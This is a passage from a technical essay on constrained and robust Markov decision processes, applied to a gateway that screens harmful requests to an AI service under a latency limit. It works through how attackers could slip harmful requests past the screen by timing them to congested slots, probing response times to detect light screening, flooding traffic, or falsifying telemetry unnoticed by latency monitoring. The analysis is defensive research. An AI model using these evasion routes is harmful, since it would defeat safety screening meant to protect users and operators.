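- An *oblivious adversary* also ignores the controller, but can do something different in each episode, including the worst possible thing.
- An *adaptive adversary with limited memory* responds to the controller's last $m$ policies, counting the present one.
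- A *best-responding adversary* looks only at the present policy and picks whatever serves its own aims best against it.
- An adaptive adversary with unlimited memory can hold a mistake from the first day against the controller for ever.

An oblivious attacker can do as much harm as a well-informed one. Someone who always sends harmful requests at nine on Monday mornings, when the service happens to be congested, gets 11 of them through without knowing anything about the screening policy. The gateway's limit fails in the same way without an attacker if a news event brings both heavy traffic and a wave of misuse. Khilji and colleagues use the term *emergent* for threats that arise from the workload itself, such as bursts and skewed load, and consider them more common than deliberate ones.

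If an attacker comes on Mondays regardless of screening, the operator can screen fully on Monday mornings and leave screening unchanged for the rest of the week. A best-responding attacker would then move to whichever congested period still has loose screening.

An intermediate case is an attacker who plans each day from the previous day's results. After a day of loose screening, the attacker sends everything in congested slots, and after a day of strict screening, spreads the requests evenly. The operator could alternate daily between loose screening (9/19) and strict screening (18/19). Concentrated attacks would then always meet strict screening and evenly spread ones loose screening, so 2 harmful requests would pass each day. On average, 37% of congested answers would be late, compared with 47.6% under permanent strict screening. This works only until the attacker notices the pattern,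 because an attacker who can predict the loose days gets 11 requests through on each of them.

Nguyen-Tang and Arora let the opponent respond to the controller's current policy as if it had been announced. This is pessimistic for a gateway, because its operator doesn't publish the policy, but it is still sensible when anyone can test the service from outside for months. It also changes how to judge a controller, because a different policy would have provoked different attacks. *Policy regret* accounts for this, unlike the more usual external regret.

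### What the attacker can change

An attacker's knowledge is of little use without some influence over the system. The attacker may be able to change which requests arrive and when, what they cost, how the state evolves, or what the controller observes. The table shows each kind of attack on the gateway while the 9/19 policy stays in place.

| What changes | Invented attack | Harmful requests that pass (limit: 2) |
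|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 harmful requests, spread evenly | 2.0 |
| Arrivals: number | 200 harmful requests, spread evenly | 4.0 |
| Arrivals: timing | 100 harmful requests, all in congested slots | 11.0 |
| Costs | New wording gets past full screening 5% of the time instead of 1% | 5.8 |
| Transitions | Extra traffic makes 20% of slots congested instead of 10% | 3.0 |
| Observations | Every slot looks congested to the controller | 11.0 |

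No change of policy can undo the attack on costs, because even full screening everywhere would let 5 requests pass. Against the attacks on timing and observations, full screening everywhere would bring the number that pass back down to 1, but it would also cause late answers. In the observation attack, the operator could repair the measurements instead.

The attack on transitions links the two limits. The controller reacts to congestion by loosening the screen, so an attacker who slows the service with extra traffic can also get more harmful requests through, without waiting for a busy period. Researchers already study attacks that slow model servers. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026) is about slowing answers by attacking the serving framework instead of the model.

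Ordinary operation can produce several of the same effects as an attack. Khilji and colleagues pair noisy or delayed measurements with attacks on observations, abrupt workload shifts with attacks that poison the environment, and service-level objectives that stand in for the real goal with attacks that corrupt the reward. A controller that fails a test under these ordinary conditions may therefore have trouble long before anyone attacks it. Passing is weaker evidence that it would withstand an attack, because accidental disturbances are not chosen to be the worst case.

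### When randomising helps

Under random traffic, a fixed schedule of full screening in nine of every nineteen congested slots did as well as a coin toss. It does much worse against an attacker who knows the schedule and sends all 100 harmful requests in the ten slots with light screening, where 20 of them pass. If the controller instead tosses a coin for each request, the attacker knows the odds but not the outcome, and only 11 pass. The share of late answers is the same in both cases.

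The benefit disappears if the attacker can see the outcome before acting. The attacker then waits for light screening, however rarely the policy uses it, and 20 requests pass again. The controller must therefore screen fully in every congested slot, which makes 50% of congested answers late. Hiding the outcome would lower that share only to 47.6% with a limit of 2, but to 28.7% with a limit of 10.

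Whether the outcome of the draw stays hidden depends on small implementation details. If the controller draws once and keeps the result for a minute, an attacker can send a harmless request first and time the response to tell whether full screening is on, since full screening takes longer. If the controller instead makes a new draw after each request arrives, the response time of one request doesn't reveal how the next will be screened.

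Randomising also does little against an attacker who needs to succeed only once and can keep trying. With an 11% chance per attempt, the chance of at least one success in twenty independent attempts is about 90%. Even with a 2% chance per attempt, it is about 33%. The limit of 2 counts harmful requests out of a fixed 100, so it does not cover an attacker who can send thousands.

### Constrained Markov games

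A *Markov game* extends an MDP to several decision-makers. In each state $s$, the controller picks an action $a$ and the attacker picks an action $b$. The next state has probability $P(s'\mid s,a,b)$, and each cost $c_i(s,a,b)$ depends on both actions. A *constrained Markov game* adds limits. *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe MARL* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the usual form of a constrained MDP with two or more agents. The attacker may have limits too, such as the supply of 100 harmful requests in the gateway example.

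The usual solution is an *equilibrium*, a pair of policies $(\pi,\mu)$ in which neither side can do better by changing its policy while staying within its own limits. In the gateway, the controller screens fully in 18/19 of congested cases and the attacker sends everything in congested slots. Screening fully less often would break the controller's limit, and the attacker cannot gain by moving requests to normal slots, where 1% of harmful requests pass, compared with 2% in congested ones.

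For a service that anyone can observe, a *leader-follower* or Stackelberg form is often more natural. The controller commits to a policy, and the attacker studies it and responds with $\mu^*(\pi)$:

$$\text{minimise } V_0(\pi,\mu^*(\pi))\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_i(\pi,\mu^*(\pi))\le d_i \text{ for } i=1,\dots,K.$$

Nguyen-Tang and Arora relate this to the scale of opponents. A best-responding opponent with its own goals leads to a Stackelberg equilibrium. If its only goal is to make the controller do badly, the result is a Nash equilibrium of a *zero-sum* game, in which one side's gain equals the other's loss.

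Both forms require the operator to know what the attacker wants. Suppose the operator plans for an attacker who wants harmful requests to pass, but the real attacker wants to make answers late. The calculated response $\mu^*(\pi)$ is then wrong, and the service may exceed the latency limit even though the plan met it against that response. A more cautious condition requires $V_i(\pi,\mu)\le d_i$ for every attacker policy $\mu$ that the operator considers possible. The operator then needs to know only what the attacker can do. This condition is close to a robust CMDP, whose limits must hold for every system model in a stated set. In the gateway example, all three versions give 18/19 because the attacker's preferred timing is also the worst one for the limit.

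Checking a given policy is easier than finding a good one. Once the controller's policy is fixed, it becomes part of the attacker's environment, and the attacker faces an ordinary MDP, or a CMDP if there is a budget. An operator can solve that problem to find the worst the attacker could do. Without a budget or other limits, the attacker does not need to randomise, because an ordinary MDP always has a deterministic solution, such as "send when congested".

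Finding the best policy is harder because the linear program from the single-player case no longer suffices in general. Altman and colleagues (2008) point out that equilibrium strategies in stochastic games may have to depend on the entire history, whereas MDPs have optimal policies that depend only on the current state. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with time, so a table listing an action for each history soon becomes too large to store.

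Some special cases remain manageable. In *Constrained Markov games with transition probabilities controlled by a single player*, Altman, Sarkar and Solan reduce a two-player zero-sum game with side constraints to a linear program when only one player affects how the state changes. This could apply to a gateway if harmful requests are too few to affect the queue and the attacker cares only about getting them through. It would not apply if the attacker floods the service, because both sides would then affect congestion.

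Lagrange multipliers can also be used in games. In *The Lagrangian Method for Solving Locally Constrained Markov Games*, each player adjusts its own multipliers according to its own constraint violations, while all the players repeatedly solve the game defined by the current multipliers. The policies converge to an equilibrium that satisfies the limits but varies over time. This suits a group of robots that all run the same procedure, but an attacker has no reason to run it, so convergence does not protect a gateway.

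### Random break-ins and a strategic intruder

Hammar and Stadler's *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (2023) models an intruder who adapts to the defence. Their later paper, *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control* (2024), instead treats break-ins as random events and uses a CMDP.

The 2024 system, TOLERANCE, runs copies of a service on several machines, or nodes. The service stays correct as long as at most $f$ nodes have crashed or been compromised. Controllers can't observe directly whether a node is compromised, so each node has a controller that estimates the probability from security alerts and replaces the node's software when the estimate exceeds a threshold. A central controller decides when to add a node by solving a CMDP that minimises the average number of nodes while keeping *availability*, the share of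 time in which at most $f$ nodes are down or compromised, above a set level. The best policy for this CMDP mixes two threshold rules at random. The linear program used to find it takes less than two minutes to solve for systems of up to 2,048 nodes.

Hammar and Stadler tested TOLERANCE on real machines with ten kinds of intrusion. Starting with three nodes, TOLERANCE achieved 99% availability. Systems that replaced software on a fixed schedule achieved 97% with a replacement every 15 minutes and 93% with one every 25 minutes. A version of the 15-minute schedule that also added nodes when alerts rose achieved 95%, and a system without any recovery achieved 8%. TOLERANCE began recovery after 1.4 minutes on average, compared with 6.1 minutes for the 15-minute schedule, but it carried out about 40% more recoveries. Starting with nine nodes, the 15-minute schedule nearly matched TOLERANCE, with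 99% availability compared with 100%.

In the model behind these controllers, an intruder compromises each node with a fixed probability per minute, independently of the other nodes and of the controllers' policies. The results depend heavily on this independence, as they did at the gateway. For example, a service might have three nodes, each compromised 5% of the time, and be able to tolerate one compromised node. If the break-ins are independent, two or more nodes are compromised together only 0.7% of the time. If an attacker instead compromises all three at once, each node is still compromised 5% of the time, but availability falls from 99.3% to 95%. TOLERANCE runs different software on its nodes to make such coordination harder, but the model cannot be used to test whether that is enough.

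Hammar and Stadler acknowledge another weakness: an attacker could cause needless recoveries by triggering many false alerts. They say that analysing this requires modelling it as a game, because the attacker would be exploiting the control policy.

Their 2023 model is a different game. The defender protects an organisation's network of 31 devices and has seven defensive actions to use in order, from revoking user certificates to blocking all outside traffic. The intruder decides when to start the attack and when to abandon it. The intruder sees everything the defender sees, plus the defender's past actions, but not the current action, because both sides choose simultaneously. The game is zero-sum. The defender gains points for acting during an intrusion and loses points for every step in which an intrusion continues unopposed and for every action taken when there is no intrusion.

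Under these rules the equilibrium is generally random, for the same reason as at the gateway. The defender is more likely to act as the estimated probability of an intrusion rises, and less likely when it has more defensive actions left. The intruder starts when the defender is unlikely to act. The defender is most exposed when it puts the chance of an intrusion at about 25%. Hammar and Stadler suggest that the intruder benefits from the defender's uncertainty, but that when the estimate is higher, the defender might use up its actions before the attack begins.

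To find these strategies, Hammar and Stadler let the two sides train against each other. In every round, each side learned a best response to the other's strategy so far and mixed it with its own earlier responses. As the intruder learned, fixed defences performed worse and the trained defence improved. By the end, intrusions lasted about two 30-second steps against the trained defence and three against a rule based on Snort, a widely used intrusion detector. A rule that acted on every alert kept intrusions close to zero, but only because it tended to use all seven actions, including blocking the gateway, before any attack had started. The trained defence blocked slightly more customer traffic than the Snort rule.

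The strategic intruder controls the timing of its attack but not the commands it runs, which are random. The alerts depend only on whether an intrusion is under way, so this intruder could not carry out the false-alert attack that threatens TOLERANCE. The defender calculates the probability of an intrusion from an assumed attacker strategy, so the estimate is wrong if the intruder behaves differently.

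The 2024 model has an explicit limit on availability but no opponent who responds. The 2023 model includes such an opponent but combines everything into one score, so an operator cannot use it to guarantee that the defence will block at most, say, 2% of customer traffic. The operator could raise the penalty for false alarms until the blocked share was low enough in tests, but the right penalty depends on the opponent. At the gateway, the right penalty fell from 237 late answers per harmful request to 24 when the attacker changed the timing. A controller that used a penalty of 24 under random traffic would screen lightly in every congested slot and exceed its limit.

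### A security controller for sliced networks

*Mitigating Security Challenges in 5G Wireless Networks* (Philip-Kpae, Imoize and colleagues, 2026) applies a CMDP directly to the security of *network slicing*, which divides one physical mobile network into several virtual ones with their own service targets. At each step, the controller can isolate a slice, limit its traffic, reroute it, change encryption keys or just monitor. Its objective is to reduce an estimated risk score, which ranges from 0.1 to 1, at low cost while keeping latency under 40 milliseconds in every slice.

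The simulation lasts 50 steps and contains one attack. At step 15 the risk score jumps to 0.95. The controller isolates a slice, and the score drops to 0.65 one step later, to 0.22 by step 30 and to about 0.10 at the end. Latency stays under the limit throughout. The only baseline is a system that monitors but does not respond, and its risk score stays at 0.95. Almost any active response would do better than that, so the result does not show that a CMDP is better than a simple rule such as "isolate the slice when risk is high".

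The equations allow the attacker to respond to the controller, but Philip-Kpae and colleagues simulated an attacker that follows one preset sequence. This is the mildest kind of oblivious adversary, because they did not search for the worst sequence. They list adversarial adaptation among the real-world factors that their simulation leaves out.

An attacker who reacts to the controller would probably strike again while the first defence was still slowing the network. The paper gives two figures for latency after the attack, so it is unclear how much margin the controller would have. The figure in a table is 38.5 milliseconds, which leaves a margin of 1.5, while the figure in the text is about 27, which leaves 13. The controller only monitors as long as latency is within its limit and the risk score is below a threshold, so an attacker could also avoid triggering a defence by keeping the score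 just under that threshold.

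## Can a controller be prepared in advance for the worst case?

An operator who knows roughly what an attacker can do can plan for the attack in advance. At the gateway, extra traffic raised the share of congested slots from 10% to 20%, which let 3 harmful requests through when the limit was 2. If the operator thinks the share could be anywhere between 10% and 20%, full screening in 14/19 of congested cases (about 74%) keeps harmful requests within the limit across that range. With 10% congestion, 1.5 harmful requests pass and 3.8% of answers are late, compared with 2.6% under the 9/19 policy. With 20% congestion, exactly 2 harmful requests pass and 7.6% of answers are late.

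A *robust CMDP* generalises this calculation. It replaces the single transition model $P$ with a set $\mathcal U$ of possible models, the *uncertainty set*, and every limit must hold for all of them. If $V_i(\pi,P)$ is the expected total of cost $i$ when the controller uses policy $\pi$ and the true model is $P$, the task is to

$$\text{minimise } \max_{P\in\mathcal U}V_0(\pi,P)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{P\in\mathcal U}V_i(\pi,P)\le d_i\text{ for } i=1,\dots,K.$$

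*Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) uses this form. The problem is an ordinary CMDP if the set contains only one model, and a *robust MDP* if there are no limits. The controller does not have to detect an attack or work out which model is true, because its policy already meets the limits under every model in the set.

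### Rectangular sets and the adversary behind them

How hard the problem is depends on the shape of the set. A set is *(s,a)-rectangular* if each state and action has its own list of possible transition probabilities, $\mathcal U_{s,a}$, and the set contains every combination of entries from those lists. The worst case then breaks up into single steps. For one cost $c$ and no limits, the best worst-case total from each state satisfies the *robust Bellman equation*:

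$$V(s)=\min_a\Big[c(s,a)+\gamma\max_{p\in\mathcal U_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V(s')\Big].$$

The controller picks the action, and the adversary then picks the worst probabilities for the next state. A computer can solve the equation by starting from $V=0$ and applying it repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. To evaluate a given policy instead of finding the best one, the computer replaces the minimum over actions with an average over the policy's choices.

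For example, suppose a queue is either calm or congested, with a cost of 1 for each congested slot and $\gamma=0.9$. The chance of congestion is between 10% and 20% after a calm slot, and between 30% and 50% after a congested one. Starting from calm, the expected discounted cost is 1.10 if both chances are at the bottom of their ranges and 2.47 if both are at the top. The robust Bellman equation gives the higher value. An attacker who could raise only one of the two chances would reach at most 1.98, but the uncertainty set with that restriction is not rectangular, because the attacker's options in one state depend on what it does in the other.

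A rectangular set therefore describes a powerful adversary, one that knows the policy, sees both the state and the action the controller has drawn, and chooses again at every step. Against a fixed policy, this adversary faces an ordinary MDP, so it gains nothing by remembering the past. The approach's most valuable property for security is that a policy that meets its limits for every model in a rectangular set also meets them against an adaptive adversary, as long as each of the adversary's moves stays within the set.

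*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes two less powerful adversaries. With an *s-rectangular* set, the adversary chooses separately for each state but not for each action. It has to choose before the controller's action is randomly drawn, so randomising can help, as it did at the gateway. With an *r-rectangular* set, all transitions are mixtures of $r$ shared distributions, and the adversary chooses those distributions. This is a suitable model for a flood of traffic, which raises the chance of congestion in many states at once.

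Without limits, efficient planning methods exist for all three shapes. For r-rectangular sets, however, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) warns that evaluating even one policy with a single shared distribution is NP-hard unless the mixtures have further structure. If they do, adding states turns the problem into an (s,a)-rectangular one.

### When the objective and a limit have different worst cases

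Limits make the problem much harder, even with a rectangular set. The robust Bellman equation relies on Bellman's principle of optimality, which can fail once a limit applies to an expected total. The linear program for ordinary CMDPs relies on a single occupancy measure, but a policy has a different one under each model.

In an ordinary CMDP, the sum $V_0+\lambda V_1$ in the Lagrangian is the total of a single cost, $c_0+\lambda c_1$, under one model. In a robust CMDP, the model that is worst for the objective may not be the one that is worst for the limit. The Lagrangian then adds totals from two different models, at most one of which can be correct.

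*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-state process in which the usual argument fails for this reason. In gateway terms, suppose the service spends each slot either answering requests or auditing old answers. In an answering slot, the controller can order an audit. The order works with some fixed but unknown probability between 25% and 75%, and an audit takes one slot. The controller earns an objective reward of 1 for each answering slot and a second reward of 1 for each audit slot. The discounted total of the second reward must be at least 0.1, with a discount factor of 0.5.

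Audits take time away from answering, so the worst case for the objective is that 75% of orders work. The worst case for the audit requirement is that only 25% do. The best policy orders an audit in 42% of answering slots and guarantees 1.727 on the objective. The Lagrangian method arrives at 1.755 instead, which no policy of this kind can guarantee. (The threshold of 0.1 differs from the one in Ma and colleagues' own numerical illustration, which is 1. No policy can guarantee more than 2/9.)

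The method finds a penalty of 2.45 units of the objective per unit of auditing. At that penalty, never ordering an audit and always ordering one both score 1.755, while the 42% policy scores only 1.727. At the original gateway, all mixtures of light and full screening scored the same at the right penalty, and the limit determined which one to use. In the audit example, the right policy scores worse than both extremes, so a controller that adjusts its penalty by feedback would tend to swing between them.

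The gap depends on which policies the controller may use. Suppose it tosses a weighted coin once, before the run begins, and orders audits at every opportunity with probability 45% and no audits with probability 55%. This policy meets the requirement in expectation and guarantees 1.755, so the gap disappears. With one known model, randomising in each slot could do just as well, but with several possible models it cannot. Ma and colleagues mention that other researchers have proved the Lagrangian argument for a different class of policies, which may be part of the explanation. An operator would have little use for the coin toss, however, because 55% of runs would contain no audits.

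These difficulties emerged over several years. According to Ma and colleagues, Russel and colleagues proposed a first method in 2020, which put worst-case totals into a standard learning algorithm. In 2022, Wang, Miao and Zou pointed out that this ignores how the worst model changes with the policy, so the algorithm doesn't follow the true gradient. Their own method corrected the gradient but assumed that the Lagrangian problem and the original have the same answer. The two-state example shows that this assumption is false in general, but it doesn't prove that every method based on Lagrange multipliers must fail.

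Knowing the right Lagrange multiplier would not be enough either. Kitamura and colleagues built a problem with only two models in which the gradients of the objective and the limit cancel at a poor policy, so a method that improves the policy in small steps stops there. With $\gamma=0.9$ and totals between 0 and 10, the Lagrangian at such a policy can be about 1.7 above its minimum.

### Treating the objective as one more limit

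Kitamura and colleagues proposed a remedy in the same 2024 paper. It sets a threshold $d_0$ for the objective, treats this as one more limit, and looks for the lowest threshold that any policy can meet. This is the *epigraph form* of the problem. For a given threshold, the largest violation of any limit in its own worst case is

$$\Delta_{d_0}(\pi)=\max_{i=0,\dots,K}\Big[\max_{P\in\mathcal U}V_i(\pi,P)-d_i\Big].$$

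A threshold is achievable if some policy brings $\Delta_{d_0}$ down to zero or below. The method finds the lowest one as follows.

1. Start with a range that must contain the best objective value. For costs between 0 and 1, it runs from 0 to $1/(1-\gamma)$.
2. Set $d_0$ to the middle of the range.
3. Search for the policy with the smallest $\Delta_{d_0}$. To do this, calculate the worst case of every total, find the limit with the largest violation, change the policy slightly to reduce that violation, and repeat. Keep the best policy found.
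4. If its $\Delta_{d_0}$ is zero or less, the threshold is achievable, so continue with the lower half of the range. Otherwise continue with the upper half.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the range is narrow enough.

The audit example maximises a reward, so the directions are reversed. The search tries 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.625 in turn, finds that all but 1.75 are achievable, and converges on 1.727. It finds the true optimum because it never adds the objective to the limit, so each step deals with only one total in one world.

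Kitamura and colleagues tested the method on randomly generated problems with five limits each. The problems had either a set of five possible models, a rectangular set of models, or a single known model. Averaged over ten random seeds, the method found policies that met the limits in all three cases. A method based on Lagrange multipliers did not meet them with the rectangular set, and a version that averaged its past policies did not meet them with the set of five models.

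Kitamura and colleagues also claimed in the paper to prove that the method always gets close to the optimum, but they have since withdrawn that claim in an erratum. The epigraph form itself remains valid. The error concerns step 3, where making small changes to the policy may lead to one that no further small change improves, even though a better policy exists. Their 2026 paper gives an example with three states, two actions, two possible models and no limits. Always choosing the second action has a worst-case cost of 0.505, and every small change to that policy raises the worst-case cost, although always choosing the first action has a cost of only 0.1.

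No other method is likely to repair the guarantee fully. Kitamura and colleagues proved in 2026 that finding a nearly optimal policy is NP-hard even with an (s,a)-rectangular set. For $\gamma=0.9$, this result covers every tolerance below 0.37 on totals that can reach 10. Even deciding whether any policy meets all the limits is NP-hard. A controller with only a few dozen states may still be manageable.

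The failure of step 3 can reduce a policy's performance but does not make it less safe, provided the set is right. The search may miss a good policy or wrongly indicate that no policy complies, but the operator can still verify any policy it finds before using it. With a rectangular set, this check is fast because each limit needs only one robust evaluation.

Ma and colleagues also avoid Lagrange multipliers. When the policy violates a limit, their algorithm updates the policy to reduce the violation. If the policy meets the limits but the objective has fallen below its best value so far, the algorithm improves the objective. Otherwise, it records the policy as the new best. In a small grid world, it learned a longer route that stayed safe when the ground turned slippery, while a version that ignored uncertainty took the shortest route. The algorithm's guarantee allows an error in both the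 objective and the limits that grows in proportion to the width of the uncertainty set, so it is weakest when the operator wants protection against a wide range of attacks. Ma and colleagues added this error term after a discussion during peer review exposed a mistake in their proof.

One important case remains easy, in which the attacker can change the costs but not the transitions. Each policy then has a single occupancy measure again, and the linear program works with a few more limits. The timing attack on the gateway is one such case, as long as harmful requests are too few to affect congestion. The program needs one limit for when all 100 harmful requests arrive in normal slots and another for when they all arrive in congested slots. These two limits are enough because any other timing is a mixture of the two. The solution is again full screening in 18/19 of congested cases.

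### False telemetry

Everything so far assumes that the controller sees the true state. An attacker who falsifies the queue length changes the controller's action, but not how the queue responds to that action. This change depends on the policy, so the operator cannot write down a fixed set of transition models for this attack before choosing a policy.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, found that policies trained to respect a limit are especially vulnerable to false observations. A limit only matters if some policies would earn more reward by breaking it, and Liu and colleagues call these policies *tempting*. They prove that when tempting policies exist and the controller can choose from a rich enough class of policies, the optimal policy has an expected cost exactly equal to the limit. Any false reading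 that raises the expected cost then breaks the limit. The gateway's 9/19 policy is vulnerable in the same way because its expected cost is also exactly at the limit.

The attack may not show up in the controller's performance. Since the optimal policy already earns as much as the limit allows, any falsification that makes it earn more must also make it break the limit. Liu and colleagues confirmed in experiments that false observations of this kind cause serious violations, while attacks designed to lower performance, the usual kind in earlier research, did not always cause them. At the gateway, making every slot look congested lets more harmful requests pass but leaves the share of late answers unchanged, so an operator who monitors only latency would not notice the attack.

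Liu and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the damage. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest change the attacker can make to an observation, and let $L$ measure how sharply the policy's action probabilities react to such a change. If the highest cost per step is $C$ and the chance of entering an unsafe state in one step is at most $p$, a policy that meets the limit $d$ without an attack has an expected total under attack of at most

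$$d+2L\varepsilon C\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}+\frac{4\gamma L\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right)\left(p+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, $C=1$, $p=0.1$ and $L\varepsilon=0.01$, the excess is at most about 2.5 on a total that can reach 10. With $\gamma=0.99$, the bound rises to 983 but the total cannot exceed 100, so the bound is useless for a controller that plans over long periods. The bound is more informative about defences. $L$ is small for a policy that reacts smoothly to its observations, but large near the switching point for a policy that switches abruptly when the queue reaches some length.

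Liu and colleagues use *adversarial training* to prepare a policy for such attacks. During training, an attacker alters what the policy observes, within the allowed range. The policy acts on the false observation, while the simulated environment responds according to the true state. The learning algorithm maximises reward and enforces the limit on these attacked runs instead of clean ones. Training uses the strong attackers from the same study, which raise either the cost or the reward. In continuous control tasks, policies trained this way kept to their limits better under attack.

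The best policy that such training could produce for the gateway applies full screening whenever a slot looks normal and in 18/19 of cases when it looks congested. Each harmful request then has at most a 2% chance of passing, whatever the telemetry shows. When the readings have not been tampered with, this policy has the same cost as protection against the timing attack.

A later study, *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026), found that adversarial training protected robots inconsistently against attackers who could not inspect the controller's internals. These attacks still caused harm, so keeping the controller secret is not a sufficient defence. Penalising policies during training for reacting strongly to small changes in observation did reduce the harm, which agrees with the role of $L$ in the bound. *Vulnerability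 Analysis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jiang, Liu and Kong, 2026) examines the same weakness in systems where software controls physical equipment.

In *TCRL*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) train policies against false observations that are linked over time. Their method estimates the worst-case safety cost directly, without modelling an attacker, and they report that it withstands linked attacks better than existing methods across a variety of tasks. This approach would remove one weakness of adversarial training, its dependence on the particular attackers used.

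Most of this evidence comes from robots and other control tasks, and it may not carry over to an AI service. Khilji and colleagues altered the observations of service controllers, with little effect on overall results, but those controllers did not have to stay within any limits. An operator can also compare telemetry from several sources, which a robot may be unable to do. For example, if the gateway times its own answers, an attacker who falsifies the servers' reports would have to falsify those times as well.

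### How wide should the set be?

Critics say worst-case planning is too cautious. Rectangular sets combine bad events that no real attacker could cause together. In the queue example, the robust Bellman equation gives 2.47, while the realistic worst case is 1.98. The protection also makes service worse when nobody attacks. In ordinary traffic, the gateway's 14/19 policy produces about 118 more late answers per 10,000 than the 9/19 policy.

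The usual reply is that the operator can use data to choose the set, by estimating a model from past traffic and including only models within some statistical distance of it. If 10% of 1,000 past slots were congested, and slots are independent, a 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 8% to 12%. To meet the limit throughout that interval, the gateway has to screen fully in 56% of congested cases. This makes 3.0% of answers late in ordinary traffic, compared with 3.8% when the gateway has to meet the limit for shares up to 20%.

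This works well for random traffic but not for an attacker, whose requests don't have to resemble past traffic. If extra traffic raises the congested share to 20%, the policy based on past data lets 2.7 harmful requests through. Past data shows how well the operator knows ordinary traffic, but the set also has to reflect what an attacker could do, such as how much traffic the gateway's rate limits would let one attacker send. Tightening those limits narrows the range of possible attacks, so the operator can then safely use a narrower set.

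Better modelling can remove some of the excess caution. Suppose an attacker can flood the service for only one hour a day. A rectangular set would allow flooding all day. If the state also records how much flooding has already happened that day, the possible transitions can depend on that amount and the set is rectangular again, although the state space is larger.

Another approach replaces the set's hard boundary with a penalty on the adversary for each departure from the estimated model, so extreme models count for less. Kitamura and colleagues show that, in problems without limits, small improvements lead to the best policy if this penalty leaves a single worst model for each policy. With limits, that condition will often fail because the objective and a limit may have different worst models at the best policy.

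Two other ways of being less cautious are harder to compute. The operator could judge a policy by its *robust regret*, the most it could fall short of the best policy for the true model. This avoids planning around scenarios in which every policy does badly. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that minimising robust regret is NP-hard even with (s,a)-rectangular sets. The operator could also assume that the attacker picks one model at the start and keeps to it. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proves that finding the best policy is then NP-hard without randomisation, and that with randomisation, a search that makes small improvements can stop at a policy that is not the best. Rectangular sets are popular partly because they are easy to compute with, so an operator who uses one may be accepting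 an unrealistically strong adversary to make the computation easier.

If the real attacker lies outside the set, the guarantee no longer applies. A weaker one survives if the true model is close to the set. Suppose costs lie between 0 and 1, and at every state and action the true probabilities differ from those of some model in the set by at most $\varepsilon$ in *total variation*, the largest difference in the probability of any event. Each step can then add at most $\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ to the expected future total, and summing over discounted steps gives

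$$\text{excess over the limit}\le\frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

For $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the excess is at most 0.9 on a total that can reach 10. With the same $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma=0.99$, it is at most 99 on a total that can reach 100, so a 1% error in the model could produce an excess almost as large as the maximum total.

The gateway's 14/19 policy gets only a little worse if the attack is a stronger version of the one the operator planned for. With 30% of slots congested instead of 20%, 2.5 harmful requests pass. The policy does much worse against a different kind of attack. If new wording gets past full screening 5% of the time instead of 1%, 5.4 pass, and if the attacker times every request for a congested slot, 6 pass. To protect against the timing attack as well, the operator would have to plan for congestion in every slot, and no allowance for congestion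 would be enough to stop the new wording.

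## Can a controller learn to stay within its limits when an opponent keeps changing the costs?

Planning for the worst case protects the gateway only against attacks the operator thought of. A controller could instead adjust to each day's results, without a list of possible attacks.

Researchers study this as an *online CMDP*. Time runs in $T$ episodes, which for the gateway could be days. In each episode an opponent sets the rewards and costs of every state and action, and the controller chooses its policy $\pi_t$ before seeing them. Let $r_t(\pi)$ be the expected reward of policy $\pi$ in episode $t$, and let $g_t(\pi)$ be its expected cost minus the limit, so that $g_t(\pi)\le 0$ means the policy is within the limit that day. Two totals measure the controller's performance:

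$$R_T=\max_{\pi\text{ allowed}}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(\pi)-\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(\pi_t),\qquad V_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t(\pi_t).$$

$R_T$ is external regret, which treats the opponent's moves as fixed, whereas policy regret accounts for how the opponent would have responded to a different policy. $V_T$ is the constraint violation. A controller learns successfully if both grow more slowly than $T$, because the average regret and average violation per episode then shrink towards zero. The usual target is growth like $\sqrt T$, which means an average of 0.01 per episode after 10,000 episodes and 0.001 after a million, ignoring constant factors. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which policies count as "allowed", because those are the policies the controller has to match.

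### Why no controller can match every policy that complies on average

Regret measures how much worse a controller does than the best fixed policy in a comparison set. The natural set contains every fixed policy whose total cost over the whole run is within the limit. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu proved in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* (2009) that no controller can keep both its regret against this set and its violation of the limit small. A problem with one state and two actions is enough to show this.

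The safe action always earns 0 and costs 0. For the first $T/2$ rounds, the risky action earns 1 and costs 1. In the remaining rounds, both actions earn 0, and the risky action costs either −1 every round (future A) or +1 every round (future B). The total cost must not exceed zero.

Let $x$ be the expected number of times the controller plays the risky action in the first half. The two futures look identical to the controller throughout that half, so $x$ is the same in both.

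- In future A, always playing the risky action costs $T/2-T/2=0$ in total, so this policy is allowed, and it earns $T/2$. The controller has earned $x$ and can earn nothing more. Its regret is $T/2-x$.
- In future B, the controller has already run up a cost of $x$ and has no way to reduce it. Its violation is at least $x$.

If $x\le T/4$, the regret in future A is at least $T/4$. If $x\ge T/4$, the violation in future B is at least $T/4$. For example, over 1,000 rounds, a controller that takes the risky action 200 times may have a regret of 300, and one that takes it 300 times may have a violation of 300.

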